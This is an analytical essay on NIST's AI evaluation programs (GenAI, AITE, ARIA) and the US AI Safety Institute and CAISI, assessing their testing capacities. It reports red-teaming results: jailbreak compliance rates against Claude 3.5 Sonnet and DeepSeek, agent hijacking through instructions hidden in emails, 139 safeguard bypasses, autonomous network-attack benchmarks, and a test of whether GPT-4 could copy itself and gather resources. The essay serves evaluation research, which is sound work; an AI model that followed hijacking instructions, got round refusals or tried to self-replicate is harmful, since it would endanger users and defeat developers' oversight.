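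The generator and detector tests alternated. NIST first generated summaries with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mixed them with human ones and gave them to the detector teams. Summaries from the generator teams' first round went into the second detector test, and those from their second round went into the third. The detector teams saw only the summaries, not the articles. Under NIST's (2024) detector plan, they ran their software on their own computers and could submit results once a day. They promised not to inspect the test texts by hand, and NIST had to trust them, as it had to trust teams in the speech tests.

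### Ranking and calibration

A detector gave each summary a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). NIST's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which it had also used for backdoor detectors. It compares every AI summary with every human one:

AUC = (pairs in which the AI summary scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

An AUC below 0.5, the score for random guessing, means that the detector tends to rate the AI summaries as more human than the human-written ones, which is a success for the generator.

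AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score also checks whether they make sense as probabilities:

Brier score = average of (score − truth)²

The true value is 1 for an AI summary and 0 for a human one. Lower scores are better. NIST averaged the scores for AI and human summaries separately because the test sets contained far more AI summaries.

Suppose a detector gives two AI summaries scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and two human ones 0.10 and 0.05. The AI summary scores higher in all four AI-human pairs, so the AUC is 1. But the average penalty is 0.565 for the AI summaries (0.70² and 0.80², averaged) and 0.006 for the human ones, which gives a Brier score of 0.29. That is worse than the 0.25 a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. A teacher who treated scores above 0.5 as proof of AI writing would also miss both AI summaries. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would fix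 this, but the teacher would need some examples with known answers to find that threshold.

### Who took part

Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* that 172 entrants registered but only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part. Three generator teams returned for the second round. Eight detector teams entered that round, and six entered the third. For comparison, Dang counted 30 participants in the main task of the 2007 test.

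The report's participant counts are slightly inconsistent, but this doesn't change the results. It gives a total of 14 organizations, but its tables contain 13 team codes, four of which appear in both tasks. One caption gives seven outside generator teams for the second round, but the table below it lists six, and three of those had entered only the first round. Some counts of the third detector round include an entry from NIST, bringing the total to seven teams instead of six.

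### Results by round

Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, counted a win for a detector if its AUC against a generator was above 0.5 and its average penalty on that generator's summaries was below 0.25.

| Detector round | Outside teams | Entries | AI summaries | Human summaries | Detectors' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 | 52% |
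| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 | 56% |
| 3 | 6 | 161, including NIST's | 1,503 | 180 | 76% |

This definition omits the penalty on human summaries, so a detector that scored nearly everything close to 1 could win while labeling most human-written summaries as AI-generated.

The rise to 76% probably overstates how much the detectors improved. The win rate counts entries, not teams, and one company made 92 of the 161 entries in the third round. Five teams had dropped out by then. The third test set also contained all 530 summaries from the second, so the returning teams had already submitted scores for nearly a third of it. NIST had removed such repeats from its pandemic search test.

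Performance was also very uneven. In the third round, one detector had an AUC of 0.997 against seven entries from one generator team. It rated every AI summary in four other entries, including two from that same team, as almost certainly human-written. A buyer who saw only an average score would miss this weakness.

Another company's only detector in that round was nearly perfect against 26 of the 50 generator entries, including GPT-4. Its scores are roughly consistent with confidently mistaking one of the 180 human summaries for AI and making almost no other errors. That would be a false alarm rate of 0.6%, but with so few human summaries the true rate could be as high as 2.6% (the 95% upper limit). A school that checked 1,000 honest essays might wrongly accuse six students, or as many as 26 at the upper limit.

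Iyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fooled the detectors in the first round. But they used a test meant for two separate samples, although the same 50 detector entries had judged both models. NIST's speech testers had compared systems item by item in 2000 for this reason. The report lists the twelve most successful detector entries against GPT-3.5, and all twelve had a higher AUC against GPT-4. GPT-4 may therefore have been easier to detect, though nine of the twelve entries came from one team and GPT-3.5 had summaries for only six of the ten topics.

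### What the pilot left out

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot covered only summaries and assumed that either a person or an AI had written each one, although people often edit AI text or use AI to edit their own. Lee and Iyer warned that they were presenting only "Descriptive Statistics" and that some entries did not look like real attempts, including one that gave every summary a score of 1. They also wanted more developers of frontier models to take part.

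For a frontier tester, a more important omission is the quality of the summaries. In 2007, NIST's assessors rated how well each summary answered the question. NIST planned to use automatic measures such as BLEU for the pilot, but the published results only cover whether detectors could spot AI writing. A fluent summary full of errors could have done very well. The staff avoided the hard part of judging open-ended output, which their predecessors had worked on for years.

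The baseline models were old by the time NIST published the report in June 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than two years earlier, in March 2023. GPT-3.5 could not take in enough text to handle 18 of the 45 topics. The generator teams may have used newer models, but NIST's comparison of named models was of little use to anyone choosing a model in 2025.

NIST closed the pilot's last round on 27 January 2025, about six weeks after the planned date of 13 December 2024. Some of the work was administrative. Before staff could use outside software to make test data, NIST's lawyers had to review its terms of service and the security office had to approve it. Generator teams also had to sign a data transfer agreement. A frontier tester inside NIST would have faced similar reviews for each new tool unless NIST made an exception.

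### Prompts that produce lies

In one pilot, NIST had teams use language models to write tests for Python programs. NIST's *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan* required teams to try both a fixed prompt and their own prompts, up to nine for each problem. The difference between the two results shows how much a model's score depends on prompting. Trying different prompts is a basic form of elicitation, which the plan left to the teams rather than NIST.

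The 2026 text challenge comes closer to testing for harm. NIST's *GenAI* describes a third kind of team, called prompters, who write instructions for other teams' models to produce either accurate text or misleading but believable text. Detectors have to judge whether AI wrote each text and estimate what share of the public would believe its main message. NIST wants to use the misleading texts to train detectors. The exercise would also measure an ability that worries governments, since a model that reliably writes believable lies could be useful for propaganda.

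Generator teams must send NIST their models in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. This requirement suits downloadable models much better than models that companies keep on their own servers.

Progress has been slow. NIST posted a plan in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It moved a discussion with registered teams from April to July and scheduled a trial run for September and October, but the two main phases still had no dates. NIST listed the text challenge and another on image watermarks as ongoing, with launches scheduled for October 2026, though it had yet to hold the text trial run or release the watermark evaluation plan.

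### How the blind-data tests work

On 27 July 2026 the division, now called the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its first tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and learn how well leading models perform on the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST withholds the test data from developers, as it does in its face recognition tests.

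NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* states that anyone may submit a model that works with the program's API, a fixed set of commands that programs use to communicate. NIST promises to protect models and data as controlled unclassified information. But if a company kept its model on its own servers, the secret images would have to leave the sequestered environment.

NIST plans to expand in four phases, from a "very limited number" of additional tests and models to hundreds of tests. It has set no dates for the phases. Testing of submitted models was due to start in August, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

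NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests:

- Quantum science (641 images). A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps single electrons. The model looks at a plot of electrical measurements and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two.
- Genomics (10,000 images). The model sees DNA sequencing data for a small region of the genome and a list of variants, and decides whether the whole list is correct.
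- Public safety (3,000 sets of three video frames). The model decides whether the frames, taken from scripted videos, are evidence of a public safety event.

In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry, "Example Model 1", an unnamed open model from the fall of 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Score | 95% interval | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
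| Quantum science | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 | At most 0.22, for giving each state a probability of 1/3 |
| Genomics | 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.50, for any constant answer |
| Public safety | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 1.00, for always answering no |

### Reading the first scores

The last column follows from the scoring rules. For quantum dots, NIST (2026) uses a three-way version of the Brier score. If the plot shows one dot and the model gives each state a probability of 1/3, the score is (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3, or 0.22. The example model did worse, at 0.27, but it may still identify the states better than chance. A model that always gave one state a probability of 1, and was right 60% of the time, would get the same score.

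The genomics result is stranger because the model did worse than guessing. NIST (2026) averages the rates of the two possible errors, so a model that guesses should score about 0.5. With 10,000 images, 0.56 is too far from 0.5 to be bad luck, and reversing all the model's answers would have improved its score. The model may have misread the images in a consistent way or misinterpreted the question. A frontier tester would try different wordings, study some of the wrong answers and run the test again. NIST's protocol uses one fixed form of question, which is fair for comparing models but can't distinguish a lack of ability from a poor prompt.

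The public safety score looks excellent, but the data can't support the narrow interval around it. NIST (2026) assumes that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss and that only 1% of cases are real events. After the same kind of scaling as in the speaker tests, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so a model that scored 0.07 must have had none. By the rule of three, its true false alarm rate could still be 0.1% or more, which would add about 2 to the score and make the model worse than one that always answers no. NIST's interval doesn't reflect this possibility because the staff calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the model's actual results. If those results contain no false alarms, neither can the samples. The speaker testers' rule of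 30 would have exposed the problem. NIST published the results as an example, so they shouldn't be given too much weight, but the mistake is surprising in a field where the division had decades of experience.

### The two programs against the eight capacities

| Capacity | GenAI pilot | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Strong, since NIST knew who or what wrote each summary | Strong, with expert checks of the scientific labels |
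| Open-ended output | Weak, with no published ratings of quality | Not tested, because answers are short |
| Secrecy | Weak, since teams held the test texts | Strong in design |
| Uncertainty | Weak, with mostly descriptive results | Mixed, with an interval for every score but one far too narrow |
| Access to companies' systems | Not needed | Voluntary, with one open model in the first results |
| Elicitation | Left to the teams | None, because prompts are fixed |
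| Weapons and cyberattack expertise | None | None |
| Speed | 14 months from launch to report | About three months from data collection to launch |

There is a strong case that NIST's skills carried over for the first and third capacities. The staff reused a good set of human texts, built a system that scored entries automatically, and applied the sequestered method from face recognition to a new kind of model. They also worked with scientists in fields they did not know, such as the four experts who checked the labels on the quantum dot images. A similar arrangement with biologists could produce a test of dangerous knowledge.

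The objection that the staff were slow applies more to the GenAI program than to AITE. NIST dates the AITE images to April 2026 and the example model's run to 1 May, so the staff could test a model within weeks of getting data. But AITE launched more than three and a half years after ChatGPT, and the first model it tested was already at least seven months old by then. A small team and a tight budget explain some of the delay, but not the choice of that model as a baseline when newer ones were available online.

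Neither program tests for the dangers that frontier testers look for. Defense One described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis", but misreading a quantum dot plot makes a model less useful, not dangerous. The programs' methods matter more here than their subjects, because testing for dangerous capabilities was the AI Safety Institute's job. The staff designed fair contests and left it to others to get the best performance from each system, as NIST had done since the 1980s.

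AITE could run a frontier model test if another agency supplied secret questions about, say, growing viruses, but NIST would have to change a lot first. It designed the program for sensitive but unclassified data, and its published results name the organizations that submitted models, which would discourage companies from entering a test of dangerous abilities.

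## The ARIA pilot: testing chatbots with people

A month after it started the GenAI pilot, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory began another program for generative AI, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It was meant to measure both what an AI system produces and what happens when people use it. NIST launched the pilot on 28 May 2024, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. The pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), came out in November. Five organizations had submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on large language models.

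Participants gave NIST login credentials for their models instead of copies. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that importing whole models for testing had become untenable as they grew. NIST's software sent each tester's messages to the participant's model over the internet without telling the tester which model it was. Frontier testers usually work this way too. But ARIA's participants were volunteers whose models had to answer at most about 2,000 prompts per scenario, and their agreement with NIST ruled out any other access to their computers. The pilot therefore gave NIST only modest practice in the fifth capacity, getting access to companies' systems.

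### Television, dinner and travel

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three scenarios, based on risks from the Generative AI Profile:

- TV Spoilers. The user names a series, and the chatbot has to discuss it without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private data, intellectual property and dangerous materials.
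- Meal Planner. The chatbot suggests food that fits the user's diet, allergies and budget. The underlying risk is that AI works worse for some groups of people than for others.
- Pathfinder. The chatbot gives travel advice and must not confidently state falsehoods, such as that a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney takes three hours. This scenario tests confabulation fairly directly.

A chatbot broke the rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it could not pass the first scenario by refusing to talk about television. This is better than counting refusals alone, which would give a high score to a chatbot that refused every request.

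The rules were sometimes hard to apply. In one of NIST's fixed prompts, the user asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Read literally, the plan penalizes a chatbot that tells this user to cook the meat through.

### Scripts, attackers and volunteers

NIST tested the chatbots in three ways. In model testing, it sent 16 fixed prompts across the three scenarios. In one, it asked about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode.

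In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots break the rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes this part as a virtual contest in September and October 2024, run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence with NIST and open to all US residents. Afterwards, a questionnaire covered how many attacks each person had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they took. These questions are useful to a frontier tester because they help distinguish a safeguard that fails once in five attempts from one that fails once in 5,000.

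In field testing, volunteers from the federal workforce used the chatbots as they normally would. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST collected the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

NIST left developers to find out most of what their models could do. In its evaluation plan, it assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly. Applications also only had to accept prompts of up to 512 characters, a limit NIST chose to reflect regular use rather than the work of specialists. Many prompts written to defeat safeguards are much longer.

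### What a spoiler can stand in for

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, gave information about "dangerous biological materials" as an example of what the spoilers represented. NIST would have needed secret questions and vetted testers to test for such information directly, but with spoilers it could use volunteers and publish its methods.

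Some of what NIST learns from spoilers could apply to other guarded information. For example, an attacker who gets a plot twist by asking the chatbot to play a role might get that information the same way. NIST can also practice recruiting red teamers and training annotators (the people who judge the conversations), and study whether a chatbot stays within a limit throughout a long conversation.

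But spoilers differ from dangerous information in important ways. Developers train their models to refuse help with weapons and often add filters, but they have no reason to keep the ending of *Friends* secret. A chatbot could leak every spoiler and still withhold weapons advice reliably, or the reverse. The spoiler test also measures only whether a chatbot withholds information it has. Almost any large model can recount the plot of *Friends*, but a frontier tester often doesn't know whether a model could give useful help with a weapon. And one sentence can spoil an ending, while making a weapon takes many correct steps, so a count of leaks is a poor measure of how much help an attacker got.

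In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues defend stand-ins by pointing to NIST's speaker tests, which used ordinary telephone conversations instead of calls to banks. This precedent is weaker than it seems because recognizing a voice is much the same task on either kind of call. Stopping a chatbot from revealing a plot twist may depend on different safeguards than stopping it from giving instructions for growing a virus.

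The design document says that each round of ARIA would have to establish how valid the stand-ins were. NIST could do this by testing the same chatbots with spoilers and with a protected set of dangerous questions, then checking whether the same attacks worked on both. NIST had checked BLEU against human judges in a similar way. The pilot had no dangerous questions, so it could not make this comparison.

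Frontier tests in biology also need stand-ins, but a better stand-in would keep the difficult part of the task, for example by asking for help with a harmless microbe that requires similar laboratory skills.

### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Mark Przybocki, the division's chief, told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that "a single number" is often not enough to describe an AI system. CoRIx is therefore a tree. The individual answers of testers and annotators are at the bottom, and each level above summarizes the one below. The top two steps are:

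score for one kind of testing = (annotators' score + testers' score) / 2

overall score = highest of the three scores

Model testing has no testers to question, so its score comes from the annotators alone. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications:

| | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
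| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For Application A's red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the testers' score was 2.24, which average 2.88. That is higher than 0.72 and 2.36, so it is the overall score. The same rule reproduces the other two applications' overall scores. Greenberg and colleagues state this rule and add that field testing uses medians in places. The published figures are consistent with medians for the volunteers' questionnaires and means for the annotators' scores.

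Taking the highest score makes sense for safety because a good result in one kind of testing can't hide a bad one in another. But it also favors scores that are too high by chance. If an application's true risk were 3 in all three kinds of testing and each estimate were typically off by about one point, the highest of the three would average more than 3.8. CoRIx has no error bars, so readers can't see how uncertain its scores are. Craig Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that NIST should not rank models with the index yet. Greenberg had spent years on speaker tests in which such errors were taken seriously, so the omission probably reflects an unfinished method more than a lack of skill.

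Application C shows how much the choice of test can matter. Its overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, although it did reasonably well with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have missed problems, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. Some prompts begin with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse anyone who had not seen the previous message.

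The result for Application B is odder, because this chatbot was supposed to withhold spoilers. Its overall score of 4.29 comes from field testing, where the volunteers' questionnaires scored 5.00, which matches the middle answer on a seven-point scale for how helpful, complete and satisfying the chatbot was. At least half the volunteers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, so the overall score reflects their lukewarm ratings rather than leaks they noticed. The red-teaming score for breaking the rules was worse, at 5.40, but it is several levels down the tree and counts both leaks and excessive caution.

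This is partly a matter of labels. Slides from a November 2024 workshop, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, show four planned scores, including one for safety. The pilot's trees cover only validity and reliability, and it is reasonable to count dissatisfied users when measuring those.

After the testing was over, NIST also decided which questions should count toward the score. It says it can decide this in advance in future. That would be better, because people who have seen the data may choose questions that give the results they expect. Some questions also seem poor at distinguishing between applications. In field testing, the three chatbots scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, although they were doing different jobs.

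### Deciding when a chatbot had broken the rules

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. For 964 of these annotations, they had to assess whether a risk had occurred. NIST's counts for the question of whether the chatbot broke the rules are:

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | Not listed |
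| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | Not listed |

Calibration was meant to make the annotators more consistent. Under the design document, they were to discuss difficult cases and resolve disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they could not agree, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote.

Among yes and no answers alone, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The later figures include far fewer judgments and may cover a different mix of conversations, so the drop doesn't show how many annotators changed their minds. But a company's estimate of how often its chatbot failed would differ greatly depending on which column it used.

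Even with reference material on the television shows, the annotators could not decide in about one case in nine. But ARIA gave existing staff much better practice than the GenAI pilot did at the second capacity, judging open-ended output. The staff wrote grading rules, trained people to apply them and published evidence of how hard that was.

### The unpublished red-teaming report

Humane Intelligence also organized the in-person exercise in October 2024 that tried out the Generative AI Profile on office software. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the red teamers found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards in two days. It describes the event, held at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of ARIA. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* treats the exercise as separate from the virtual pilot and does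 not name the government partner.

The participants wrote a report on their findings, but it never came out. One of them complained in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), after WIRED covered the exercise that August. The post notes that it was January 2025 at the time, the month President Trump returned to office, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". The Decoder says the reasons were reportedly political. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. New administrations often hold up their predecessors' publications for review, which could have stopped the report even if no one objected to its findings.

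The number 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the red teamers made, how serious the failures were, and how many were variations on the same trick. The full report might have included some of this information.

The unpublished report matters more to the counterfactual than the number does. NIST's older tests were influential largely because it published the results. If politics did stop this report, existing staff would have faced the same pressure as outside recruits, and findings about dangerous abilities would have been even more sensitive.

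### After the pilot

NIST had planned a full evaluation for spring 2025 and expected eventually to use hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. In June 2026 its resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot and its workshop. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* published on 18 September 2026. The manual sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation but does not report a new round of results. Przybocki and Greenberg, from the old testing staff, helped write it.

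The pilot was slow for frontier testing. NIST ran the red teaming within five months of launching ARIA but took about another year to publish the pilot report, by which time the developers could have replaced the models several times.

### Why ARIA tested everyday harms

ARIA's focus on everyday problems, such as food allergies and bad travel advice, is weak evidence of what NIST's existing staff would have chosen on their own, because dangerous capabilities were already the AI Safety Institute's job. The staff may still have preferred everyday problems. Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that they had chosen impacts that could occur in many sectors, which fits NIST's habit of building tests that many organizations can use.

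In a May 2024 FAQ, NIST (2024) called ARIA a "new internal NIST effort" that would "inform the work" of the institute. The institute's consortium of outside organizations might later help run larger tests of a similar kind. So NIST expected ARIA to develop methods the institute could use, but the FAQ doesn't exclude dangerous capabilities from ARIA.

It also says that ARIA partly met an instruction in President Biden's October 2023 executive order to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities. The order asked for a focus on capabilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. So ARIA's staff had some license to work on dangerous capabilities, and the June draft shows that they had biological materials in mind. But they chose a version of the problem they could study openly with volunteers, probably mostly because the institute existed, though their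 own habits must have contributed.

The design is harder to explain by the division of work, which did not stop the staff from varying the fixed prompts or trying to draw out each model's full ability. The staff also kept the laboratory's rule that NIST tests only systems submitted by their owners. Under that rule, NIST could not have tested a Chinese model that anyone can download unless its developer had submitted it. The director could presumably have changed the rule for frontier testing, but the staff would have had to give up part of what made companies trust them.

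The August 2024 plan lists a team of eight NIST staff members and three associates, who work with NIST but aren't employees. Some of the staff had long experience. Jonathan Fiscus, who led the model testing, had worked on the broadcast news tests in 1998. NIST's lists don't identify recent hires, so they don't show how many of the other staff had joined for this kind of work. The backgrounds given for the five leaders include phonetics, psychology and genetics, but not computer security or weapons.

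The workshop slides list only one person under red teaming, Patrick Hall, a NIST associate who co-owns a research company. The strictest reading of the counterfactual includes associates among NIST's own people, so it covers Hall but not Humane Intelligence, which helped NIST run the part of ARIA that came closest to frontier testing.

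## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors inside NIST

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its job included testing for dangerous capabilities, which the old division's programs left out. The Commerce Department chose some of the institute's leaders from NIST and others from outside.

### Who led it

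In February 2024 the department named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Tabassi was the institute's main link to NIST's established laboratories. She had developed a measure of fingerprint image quality, worked on the face tests and led the AI Risk Management Framework. She therefore knew how to design a fair test and get companies to agree on a document, but none of this work had involved getting a language model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse.

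Paul Christiano, whom Raimondo named head of AI safety in April, had led language model alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the center's evaluation team, which later became the independent group METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. At the institute, Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. Another newcomer, Adam Russell, had managed research programs at DARPA and IARPA, two agencies that had sponsored many of NIST's older tests.

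VentureBeat reported in March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, that some NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. At least two anonymous sources said employees feared Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that officials had rushed the hiring.

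Two anonymous sources can't show how widespread the objections were. The reported complaint was about independence, not Christiano's ability to do the job. A testing group of only existing staff might have avoided this dispute, but it would still have needed someone to do the work Christiano was hired for. He was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

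### Agreements with the companies

The institute first received a frontier model's test results from its UK counterpart. In June 2024 the UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it and shared the results, according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

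It is unclear how much the outside recruits helped the institute get access to companies' models. Companies may have been more willing to open their models to people who understood them. But leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023, before the institute existed, that they would allow outside testing before release. The old division could probably have used that promise to get some access too, though perhaps not permission to attack the safeguards.

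The arrangement continued after a change of president. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Later that month the department removed the section describing the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

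### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Before the release, the institutes tested the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their initial findings. They published a technical report on the test four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Staff first ran the model on a development set, practice tasks that did not count toward the results, and read records of its actions to find problems that were holding it back. They then changed the prompts and tools and ran the full test. This is a simple form of elicitation, which NIST's older programs had left to the entrants.

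Many tests ran the model as an agent on an isolated machine, as in the network break-in example. At each step, the model received a record of its actions so far and wrote out its reasoning before choosing the next one.

The tests covered four areas:

- Cyberattacks. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a hidden string. It gave the model ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The model solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once, compared with 35% for the best of three other models. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The model solved 90% of those at the level of a technical person without security training, but 36% of those for an apprentice with one to three years' experience.
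- Biology. The US institute used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical research tasks. The model did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. With software tools, it did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.
- Software and AI development. The US institute gave the model nine machine learning problems, scored so that 0% was the starting solution and 100% was the best human result. The model averaged 57%. The previous version of Claude averaged 46%, though the summary gives 48% for the best comparison model.
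- Safeguards. Both institutes used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One UK attack, developed against the previous version, got the new model to comply with 78% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five.

The tools made a large difference on the sequence questions, so a tester who used plain questions and answers, as NIST did in its blind-data tests, would have underestimated the model there. The UK testers also investigated some failures by giving the model hints. In one challenge, they supplied the right strategy and part of the code, and the model still could not write a working attack. That failure is better evidence that the model lacked the ability than ten failures with a single prompt would be.

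The next table compares parts of the joint test with NIST's other work.

| Part of the joint test | Closest NIST work outside the institute |
|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Companies sent prototypes to the face tests, but they wanted a high ranking |
| A hidden string that proves success | TrojAI, in which the testers knew which models had backdoors |
| An isolated computer environment | TrojAI's virtual machines |
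| A model that acts through software tools | None |
| Changing prompts and tools to raise the score | None, because entrants tuned their own systems |
| Comparison with human experts | Human-written summaries in the summarization tests |
| Jailbreaks | ARIA's red teaming, which took place at about the same time |
| Grading by a language model, with human checks | Checks of BLEU and other automatic scores against human judges |
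| Error bars | Speech, speaker and face tests |
| Secret tasks | Face tests |

Existing staff therefore had useful experience for much of the test, but not for building agents or improving a model's performance. They were better prepared than the institute to keep test questions secret. All four US benchmarks were public, so their questions could have been in the model's training data. The model scored slightly lower on the UK testers' private challenges, which contamination might explain, although the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

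The institutes warned that their findings did not show whether the model was safe to release. They tested OpenAI's o1 in three of the same areas that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### DeepSeek and Kimi

By the time the institute became CAISI in June 2025, anyone could download capable Chinese models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing several DeepSeek models with US models. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the US models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

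These agent tests involved hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. CAISI had built a copy of an office software suite for this work and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. NIST also describes an automated system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the ones that work best, since a fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The old division had run contests for software that found backdoors, but it had not built a comparable system for generating attacks.

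CAISI also judged whether DeepSeek's answers repeated Chinese government narratives, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more such tests. Their results are harder to interpret than those of a hidden-string test, because someone has to decide which statements count as propaganda. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST describes as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

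In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. This was faster than any new test the old division had run, though the assessment used existing benchmarks.

One benchmark uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, at 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code. The best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

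The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack took 32 steps, and the testers estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Best US models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but one success proves that the model can do it in these conditions. The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, because nobody was defending it and setting off an alarm had no consequences. In the 2024 test, Claude had not solved any Cybench challenge that took the first human team more than 75 minutes.

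The testers switched off the safeguards on the US companies' models to measure their full ability, which they could not have done without the companies' cooperation. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Two kinds of accuracy

NIST's statisticians contributed most visibly to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), which CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two things a benchmark score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions the testers could have asked.

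The two often have nearly the same estimate but different uncertainty. In the published Cybench results for Claude, for example, the model made ten attempts at each of 40 challenges and succeeded 26.5% of the time. It solved eight challenges every time, never solved 27, and solved the other five 90%, 70%, 40%, 40% and 20% of the time.

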